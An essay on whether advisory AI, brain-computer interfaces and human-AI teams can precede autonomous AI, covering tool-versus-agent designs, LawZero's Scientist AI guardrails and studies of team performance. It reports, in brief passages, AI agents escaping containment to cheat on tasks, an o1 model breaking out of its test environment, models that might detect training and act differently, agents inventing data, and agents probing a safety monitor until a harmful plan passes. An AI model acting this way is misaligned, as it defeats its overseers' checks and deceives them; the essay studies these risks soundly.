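Interfaces also depend on AI. Willett and colleagues found that a better language model would have cut their system's error rate from 24% to 17% using the same brain signals. Interfaces therefore tend to improve after AI does, which makes it harder to develop them before autonomous AI. They could still come first if governments halted frontier AI, because speech decoders can use language models far smaller than the most advanced ones.

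### Surveillance, manipulation and security

Nielsen used the brain-computer interface as an example of a technology that some people find obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. The case for calling it offensive has become stronger as decoders have improved, because a device that reads intended speech may also pick up words its user meant to keep private. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralyzed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and could sometimes detect numbers the volunteers were silently counting. Jiang expects better sensors to reveal emotions, preferences and half-prepared actions before the user has decided to express them.

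To prevent accidental leaks, Kunz and colleagues also tested a decoder that stayed off until the user imagined an unusual password, which it recognized more than 98% of the time. The password doesn't protect people from a company or government that controls the software. programjames replies that anyone who values privacy can choose not to share brain data, and that religions already police thought more effectively than a state with a few headsets could. The first reply is weak because, in the post's own scenario, employers benefit from the recordings and staff who refuse might lose their jobs. The second holds only while headsets are scarce, and the researcher Damien Coyle thinks wearable interfaces could become common in five to ten years, according to Atlantico's *Connexion cerveau-machine* (2026).

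The law offers some protection. In 2023 Chile's supreme court ordered a headset company to delete a former senator's brain data, and in 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data. In *OUR BCI* (2026), trial participants in the BCI Pioneers Coalition make recommendations in 13 areas, including consent, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial ends. More than 350 people with retinal implants lost support for their devices when the company Second Sight ran into financial trouble.

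Manipulation becomes a more serious danger when a device can write to the brain. Deep brain stimulation already changes some patients' moods or makes them more impulsive as a side effect. A company could in principle adjust stimulation to keep customers using its product, and they might experience the desire to continue as their own. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) raises autonomy, privacy and inequality as concerns about enhancement implants in particular. Advertisers and chatbots also manipulate people, as defenders of implants can point out, but a person can put down a phone, and a screen doesn't give its operator direct access to the brain.

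Implants can also be hacked. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues used a cheap scalp headset to narrow down volunteers' bank details and PIN digits from their brain responses to pictures. A wireless implant that connects to the internet would be a much more valuable target, especially in the head of an official or an AI safety researcher. Since 2023 American law has required makers of connected medical devices to show that they can find and fix security flaws. Designers can reduce the danger further by having the implant process signals locally, using hardware to limit stimulation, and giving the user a physical off switch. These measures suit a device that lets a paralyzed person type, but they are harder to keep in one meant to connect a brain as closely as possible to a powerful AI system.

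## Can powerful AI be built to advise people instead of acting on its own?

Developers can build powerful AI that only advises people, and many AI products already work this way. Keeping such a system in an advisory role is much harder. A few lines of code can turn a program that answers questions into an agent, and users who want work done quickly have a reason to add them. Even a system that never acts on its own can end up making the decisions if people approve whatever it recommends.

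### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for tool AI in a critique of a group that wanted to design a safe superintelligent agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky's definition of tools and agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then takes that action, while a tool gives a person a readable summary of the calculation, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and could build even an AGI as a tool. The tool would have no goal that tricking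 its user could serve, and the user would review its advice before acting.

This works well for routes because a driver can judge a route. But if someone asks for the best plan to end malaria, the system may recommend one with a serious drawback that its summary leaves out, and the user may not know enough to notice. A system's choice of wording might also do harm. A medical program that picks whichever report is most likely to prove correct might pick one so frightening that it makes the patient worse. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* suggests that a true tool would find the answer first and then decide separately how to present it, so that it never chooses a presentation for its effect on the reader.

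### Drexler's AI services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. If people were planning a hospital, one service might draft designs, a second estimate costs and a third look for safety flaws, while the people choose among the results. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could become as general as an AGI without containing any system that pursues long-term goals. Safety would come from the narrow tasks, the services that check one another, and the people who decide how to combine them.

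Drexler argued that people could get most of the benefits of powerful AI without agents. He did not claim that this would stop anyone from building them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

Since 2019, AI companies have mostly come to train one general model and use it for many tasks, instead of training a separate system for each. They can still give the model bounded jobs, but checks are weaker when the same model does the work and reviews it. If it designs a hospital and then inspects the design, it may overlook the same flaw twice.

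### Aguirre's three-property test

Anthony Aguirre would allow many AI systems that act on their own. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he rules out only AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is very capable but narrow. A small language model is general but not very capable or autonomous. Aguirre counts all three as tools. He thinks systems with two of the properties are more useful than these but riskier, and need careful management.

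For protection beyond leaving out one property, Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions and wants guarantees that limit what a system does by itself. He uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical estimate of the chance of failure, with a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that an off switch always works. Developers can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do so for much larger ones.

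Aguirre admits that the rule would delay cures for diseases by ruling out AGI. He pairs it with limits on computing because generality and intelligence take enormous amounts of computing power to create. Adding autonomy takes much less, so a general and very capable adviser complies with the rule only until someone connects it to a program that carries out its advice.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to remove the goals from the model itself. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He and his colleagues at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, trace this behavior to training. Language models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then developers reward the models for answers that people like.

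The alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, which gets a probability of 0.05. The Predictor doesn't hold a conversation, follow instructions or try to please anyone.

The Predictor's training differs from that of a language model in two ways. First, software sorts the training text into facts and "communication acts". Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a certain person said something at a certain time. If an executive writes that a drug is safe, the Predictor learns that the executive made this claim, and has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. It should therefore learn to explain human claims and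 motives without copying them.

Second, training must not depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. LawZero calls this consequence invariance and illustrates it with a soccer player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. If training rewarded the Predictor for accurately forecasting events it could influence, it might learn to do the same. LawZero would instead train it on a fixed set of past data, so influencing events could not earn it a reward. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks.

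Separate software, called the scaffold, uses those forecasts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer does not. It then compares the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The scaffold withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α,

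where α is a limit set by the designers. LawZero imagines a user who asks whether a certain recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks the recipe has a 55% chance of working and that saying so has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1%, the difference would be −0.85 − (−6.91) = 6.06. With a limit of 0.5, the user would get no prediction.

The limit applies to each answer, so small risks can build up. An answer that multiplies the odds of harm by 1.1 adds only 0.095 to the log odds and would be within the limit. But if 50 such answers compounded, they would raise a 0.1% chance of harm to more than 10%. Designers would also need a limit on the total risk from many answers.

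### LawZero's 2026 results

LawZero's main technical result so far is a mathematical safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove that, under stated assumptions,

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than the designers accept. If all untrained Predictors were grouped by how far their answers are, overall, from the best estimates the data allow, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

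Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users to let the chatbot seriously harm them all. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives the Predictor no reward for causing harm.

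The chatbot calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But correlated errors are the main reason to doubt that R is tiny. A single mistake, such as treating emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one in 1,000 otherwise accurate Predictors made that mistake, R would be at least one in 1,000.

Nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors separately and searching for dangerous ones among them. Finding many dangerous ones would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that it is. The researchers also specify what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but do not yet provide an algorithm for it. Scientist AI is so far a design with a proof about one of its risks, and nobody has shown that it can predict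 as well as ordinary models.

The proof covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that it does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. The proof also cannot reveal everything the Predictor has learned. A second component, the Explainer, proposes reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor assigns each a probability, but some knowledge might never be put into words.

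In a separate experiment, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal signals of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) while the models processed one sentence of a text. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often perfectly. One kind of disturbance resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently then. This possibility strengthens the case for a method that does not reward strategic behavior.

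LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for the work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI.

### Forecasts, evidence and negotiation

Existing kinds of AI can already help people make decisions. A forecasting tool can break a question into parts, search for evidence, make many estimates and average them. A minister might ask the tool how likely a medicine shortage is with a proposed trade restriction and without it. If the answers are 12% and 4%, the minister still has to decide whether the restriction is worth the extra risk.

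Users can check an adviser's forecasts against later events. The Brier score squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A long record of these scores lets users base their trust in an adviser on its accuracy rather than on how convincing it sounds.

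Other tools check evidence. Aguirre proposes systems that trace a claim from the raw data through the analysis to the conclusion, so that people can see the evidence for it. Such a tool might show that a newspaper changed "may reduce" to "prevents". Community Notes, on the social network X, shows a correction only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Negotiators could tell a program their priorities without revealing them to the other side. Suppose two countries are negotiating over inspections and a timetable. One gives inspections 70 points out of 100 and the timetable 30, and the other does the reverse. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 70. A program can search for such trades across hundreds of issues.

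For larger groups, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine in 2024. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might support. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the broadest support. The participants then criticize it, and the system revises it.

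### Forethought's case for speeding these tools up

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people should deliberately speed up the development of such tools. They want better tools for judgment and coordination, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as AI that helps with alignment research. Because AI is advancing so quickly, having a tool even a few months earlier could matter a great deal if those months are critical.

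Before general progress in AI yields a useful tool, someone has to collect suitable data, find a way to grade the answers, design the software and persuade people to use it. Suppose that in a year models will be good enough to assist treaty negotiators, and that this other work takes 18 months. If the work starts when the models are ready, negotiators get the tool in two and a half years. If it starts now, they get it in 18 months, without AI itself having to advance any faster.

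Building AI tools that advise people is among the more practical forms of differential technology development, because a small team can do much of the work. It makes the most sense for tools that companies have little reason to build. Businesses will pay for sales forecasts, but few customers will pay for a tool that helps two rival governments verify a treaty. Some of these tools could also do harm. For example, software that helps governments cooperate could help companies fix prices.

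*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that good planning tools would make later agents more dangerous, because an agent could use them as soon as it arrived. The post even considers speeding up the development of agents so that they arrive while the tools are still weak. That would always have been risky, and there is less reason to do it now that developers routinely turn new models into agents. But the objection is a good reason to favor tools that check a treaty or trace a claim over general-purpose planners.

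### From operator to observer

Most AI products fall somewhere between a pure adviser and an independent agent. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels of autonomy, based on the role the user plays. They apply several of these levels to the same AI system and the same request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

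| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and asks for search terms or summaries along the way |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks the user which topics to pursue |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but asks for consent to risky steps |
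| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes the job alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. Developers can have a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple one run all day unsupervised. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the range of things a system can do. A program that only does arithmetic may need no supervision, while one that can browse the web and run code may need a lot.

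This makes the difference between a tool and an agent a matter of degree. Someone who wants to keep AI in an advisory role therefore has to say which level is acceptable for each task. Level 4 might be fine for booking a train but reckless for changing the safety settings of a chemical plant.

### How a short program turns answers into actions

Suppose that a model can do nothing but answer questions. A programmer could turn it into an agent like this:

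```
history = ""
while True:
    answer = ask_model(goal + history + "What command comes next?")
    if answer == "finished":
        break
    result = run(answer)
    history = history + answer + result
```

A shop owner sets the goal to "make the website faster". The program prompts the model for the next command, and the model outputs one that lists everything running on the shop's computer. The program runs it, adds the list to the history and prompts the model again. The list shows that a backup job is using most of the memory, so the model outputs a command that stops the job. The program runs that too. The next result shows that the website is now fast, and the model outputs "finished".

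The model only answered questions, but the shop lost its backups because the line containing "run" executed those answers as commands. If the programmer adds a line that requires the owner's approval before each risky command, the owner changes from an observer to an approver, and deleting that line reverses the change.

A Predictor without goals can become an agent in much the same way. Suppose a marketing program uses it to estimate how likely each of three emails is to persuade a customer to buy. The Predictor gives 12% for a reminder, 31% for a discount and 44% for a false warning that the price will double tomorrow. If the program always sends the email with the highest probability, it will send customers the false warning, even though the Predictor's estimates were honest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent.

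### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues that people will keep turning advisory AI into agents because agents are more useful. Drivers want to arrive more than they want good directions, and investors want profits more than stock tips. Human review also slows decisions down. Suppose an AI system takes 10 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another 10 to review it. Removing the person cuts the time from 20 minutes to 10. As the AI gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, removing the person cuts the time from 11 minutes to 1.

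People may also stop adding anything to what the AI could do alone. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, the players at first improved the results by choosing among the computer's suggestions. Around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, sometimes errors as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn. For example, if one of 1,024 changes to a program introduced a fault, a system that can choose which version to test next can find the change in 10 tests, because each test rules out half of the remaining changes. A system that receives results for randomly chosen versions needs about 720 results for an even chance of finding it. Gwern adds that an agent can always do as well as a tool by only giving answers.

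The first argument is very strong, and the rapid spread of agents supports it. The second is a weaker argument for agents that act in the world. Many of Gwern's examples are choices a system makes about its own computation or training, such as which part of a picture to examine or which data to study next. A developer can allow those choices without letting the system send emails or move money. The advantage is harder to give up when learning requires real experiments, as in drug development.

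*Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI asked for the best plan to reach a goal might also recommend letting it act on its own, because it may be the most powerful resource available. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training AI to be more effective makes it more driven, whether or not its developers want this. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

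### Can law, training or a second AI prevent it?

Gwern accepts that regulation may slow the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to remain. A general ban on loops like the one above would be almost impossible to enforce, because any programmer can write one. Rules about particular decisions are more realistic. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify how autonomously an agent behaves, so that a bank could refuse to deal with agents above a certain level. Such measures could keep people in charge of many important decisions, but they would do less against a superintelligent agent, because one violation might be enough.

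Training without goals addresses Yudkowsky and Soares's concern. If Scientist AI works, its Predictor will not acquire drives as it gets better. But this would not control what people build around the Predictor, as the marketing emails show. It is also unclear whether such a Predictor could match models that learn by trial and error. If it couldn't, developers would have a commercial reason to return to ordinary training.

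To address the commercial pressure, LawZero would let agents act but have a Predictor check their actions first. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and separate software allows the installation only if the risks are below fixed limits. In the short program above, this would take one more line before "run". The check could be much faster than a human review, so users would have less reason to remove it.

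This is the most promising of the three replies, but a capable agent may search for plans until one gets through. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans. If the agent proposes 500 different harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the system stops and alerts a person after three rejections, the chance falls to about 3%. The check therefore needs both a limit on attempts and a Predictor that can interpret the agent's plans well enough to detect harm.

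### When the adviser decides and a person signs

An adviser can have most of the power over a decision without taking any action. Suppose an AI system narrows 1,000 budgets down to three and a mayor picks one. Choosing one of three takes about 1.6 bits of information, while choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10. By this measure, the adviser has made more than four-fifths of the decision. The mayor may still be in control if the three budgets differ in the ways that matter to the city, but the mayor hasn't seen the 997 that the adviser rejected.

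As an adviser proves more reliable, people trust it more and check it less. Gwern describes signs that operational pressure was turning the American officers who oversee military drones into rubber stamps.

An AI adviser might also be good at persuasion. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Aguirre expects companies to use AI assistants to influence their customers, much as social networks already compete for attention. He proposes giving assistants a legal duty of loyalty to their users, like a lawyer's duty to a client. This duty would help if a company wanted to use the assistant to sell something, but not if the assistant misled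 its user because of a goal nobody knew it had.

A Predictor that only gives probabilities would be less able to persuade people, since its wording isn't chosen for that purpose. But someone still decides which questions to ask it and which answers the mayor sees.

European courts have begun to consider how much influence advice has. People in the European Union generally have a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by computer. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign off on the result.

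Organizations can also test whether their staff are still making decisions themselves. They could ask an official to judge some cases before seeing the AI system's advice, or have a second system argue for an option the first rejected. They could occasionally insert a bad recommendation and see whether anyone objects. These checks take time and bring back some of the delay that leads people to prefer agents.

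## Do people with AI advice do better than people or AI alone?

People with AI advice usually do better than people working alone. But when AI is better than people at a task, adding a person usually makes the result worse. That threatens any plan to put augmentation first, because it gives employers a reason to remove the person. Teams do better than either people or AI alone mostly where people are still better than AI at the task, or where the person and the AI system do different parts of the work.

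### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Most of the AI systems classified things or made predictions, and few were chatbots. Every experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

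g = J × (average of teams − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

J corrects for small samples and is usually just below 1. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points and teams average 6.4 points more than people alone, g is about 0.64. This was the average g across the experiments, and it means a typical team did better than about 74% of unaided people. But teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI system, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

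The average combines gains and losses. Teams did better than either people or AI alone when people were better than AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, recognizing birds in photographs and spotting fake hotel reviews. The third row of the table comes from a 2024 trial in which Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4.

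| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing difficult cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who could recognize most birds could also tell when the AI had probably made a mistake. With the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, so they often overruled the AI when it was right.

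### When a weaker partner still helps

A person can be less accurate than an AI system and still improve its answers, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both estimate house prices, neither is consistently too high or too low, and the team takes a weighted average. The person can improve the result only if

correlation between their errors < AI's typical error / person's typical error.

If the AI system is typically wrong by $10,000 and the person by $20,000, mixing in the person's estimate can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. Suppose the correlation is 0.2. The best mixture then gives the person's estimate a weight of about 14%, and the typical error falls from $10,000 to about $9,600. If the team weights both estimates equally, the error rises to about $12,000. The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, so a team can easily do worse than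 AI alone even when the person knows something useful.

Many of the experiments gave people no help in deciding how much weight to give the AI's advice. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision, which is how most decision support works. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but with so few results this could be chance. Teams also did better at creating things such as text or images than at choosing among fixed options. The average for creative tasks was positive (0.19), but it also wasn't clearly different from zero.

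### The 2026 update

The 2024 results might have been out of date once people could talk to AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched the literature, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, so the estimate of the loss is much less certain than the estimate of the gain. Teams that divided the work did better here too, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may explain it.

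Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies, which usually test models a year or more behind the best ones. If the 2024 pattern holds, stronger models should increase the average loss, because AI will outperform people at more tasks.

Neither analysis settles whether to keep a person involved, because average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and one costs $1 million while the other 49 cost $1,000 each, for a total of $1,049,000. A reviewer who adds ten $1,000 mistakes but has an 80% chance of catching the $1 million one lowers the expected cost to $259,000, even though the team is less accurate than the AI alone. This is the best argument for keeping people involved in dangerous decisions, but it holds only if the reviewer can recognize the big mistake.

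### Trials in medicine

Medicine has some of the largest trials, and their results depend heavily on how the doctor and the AI system share the work.

In the 2024 diagnosis trial, GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors, although it scored far higher than they did when the researchers used it alone. Goh and colleagues ran a second trial in 2025 with 92 doctors, who had to decide how to treat patients rather than diagnose them. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so they added nothing measurable to the AI system's performance.

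Patients may get even less from AI advice. In a study published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some of the AI users left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion.

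AI helped more in Kenya, where it checked clinicians' work. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the project. The software monitored each clinician's notes and warned them only when it detected a likely mistake. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They formed their own opinion before seeing the advice, so they were less likely to just copy it.

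A Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women tested a way to divide breast screening between AI and radiologists. Two radiologists normally examine every scan. In the trial, AI first estimated the risk, and only one radiologist examined the low-risk scans. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that this approach found 29% more cancers while radiologists did 44% less reading. A follow-up in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial shows that AI improved the service, but it had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

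### Trials in software and office work

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without permission to use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. Outside experts had predicted an even larger speedup. Those in economics expected AI to cut the time by 39%, and those in machine learning by 38%, according to a passage quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

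METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less. The uncertainty range of each estimate includes a small slowdown. Both estimates are also probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for this and estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favor AI.

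The first trial is therefore weak evidence about AI in late 2026, but it is still good evidence that people can't judge how much AI helps them, because the programmers' estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 professionals doing 16 office tasks, such as analyzing data or designing a logo. Those who fitted AI into their usual way of working were 24% faster, while those who handed whole tasks to AI were 18% slower, mainly because they had to check and repair the results. Agents working alone took at least 88% less time and cost at least 90% less than people, but their work was worse and sometimes contained invented data. An employer who can tolerate lower quality may still prefer the agent. Agents have also improved a great deal since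 the study.

### Trials in forecasting and science

Advice from AI makes ordinary forecasters more accurate. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to predict events such as future exchange rates, and reported in 2025 that those who could consult a strong language model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one. The strong model helped even when the researchers told it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Participants may have benefited from discussing the question as well as from the advice.

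Good advice may not be enough in laboratory science, because handling cells and liquids takes practice that an adviser can't provide. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 beginners attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The beginners with AI did somewhat better on most individual steps, so AI may have helped a little.

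### How chess teams lost their lead

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played the first match of advanced chess, in which players use computers. Computers calculated better than people but misjudged long-term plans, so human judgment still helped.

In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method of working with a machine could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a machine with a poor method. The result became a popular argument that people would always have a place beside AI.

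The advantage did not last. As Gwern recounts, human errors increasingly decided these games from about 2007. The best programs now have ratings of around 3,600 on computer rating lists, while the best people are just above 2,800. Under the formula that chess ratings use, a player who is 800 points weaker can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101,

or about one point in a hundred games. (The lists are separate, so the comparison is only approximate.) A person at that disadvantage can rarely tell when the program is wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly all top games now end in draws.

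Chess is unusually favorable to machines because its rules never change and a program can practice against itself millions of times. A doctor or a diplomat also has information that no program does, such as what a patient's family said in the corridor. Other fields may therefore change more slowly than chess did, and some may never change as completely.

### Kulveit's cyborg periods

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit uses the term "cyborg period" for the time when teams of people and AI do better than either alone. Before this period, people outperform AI, which helps them a little at most. Once it ends, AI is so good that people add nothing or get in the way. The period differs by field and may be long, short or missing. Kulveit suggests that global supply chains have been in their cyborg period for decades.

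Kulveit thinks the periods when human-AI teams outperform both people and AI alone could be decisive for the risk from AI. During these periods, teams can do more than people ever could and know more about what advanced AI will look like, while people still have enough influence to change course. People will be better prepared if AI speeds up alignment research or negotiation before it speeds up the building of more powerful AI. They can also practice working in teams before such a period begins in their own field. Some researchers worry that very capable human-AI teams could become dangerous.

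The idea makes the case for augmentation more specific. AI advice only has to keep people competitive in the right fields for long enough to solve alignment or agree on rules. But that work has to be finished before the advice stops keeping people competitive, and nobody can know in advance when that will be.

### Which fields are still in a cyborg period?

Few researchers test people, AI and teams of both on the same current task, so the evidence for late 2026 is mostly indirect. In forecasting, AI seems to be just catching up with the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots on Metaculus by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

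Combining professionals' and bots' forecasts is useful when the two are about equally accurate. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by about 11%. But neither comparison shows how well professionals would do if they could see the bots' forecasts. If the bots keep improving while the professionals do not, averaging will help less.

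For research, the evidence is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested judgment about which experiments to run on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months, which suggests they matched the experts around mid-2026. If so, the cyborg period for this kind of work, when people and AI together do better than either alone, may last months, compared with about a decade in chess.

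The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models stopped at their first attempt, had trouble identifying the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two of them reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

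The two tests probably gave different results because success is easier to measure in one than in the other. An experiment in AI research often produces a score, so a model can check whether an idea worked. A report has no such score, so someone has to judge whether a finding is important or a draft is dull. If this explanation is right, people's help will matter longest where success is hard to measure. That is encouraging for alignment research, much of which is hard to check, but it also means that AI will speed up AI development first.

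In software, people working with AI still seem to do better than either alone, although the person's part has changed from writing code to directing agents. In medicine, it depends on the task. AI does as well as or better than doctors on written cases, but in a clinic someone has to examine the patient, notice what the patient leaves out and take responsibility for the treatment.

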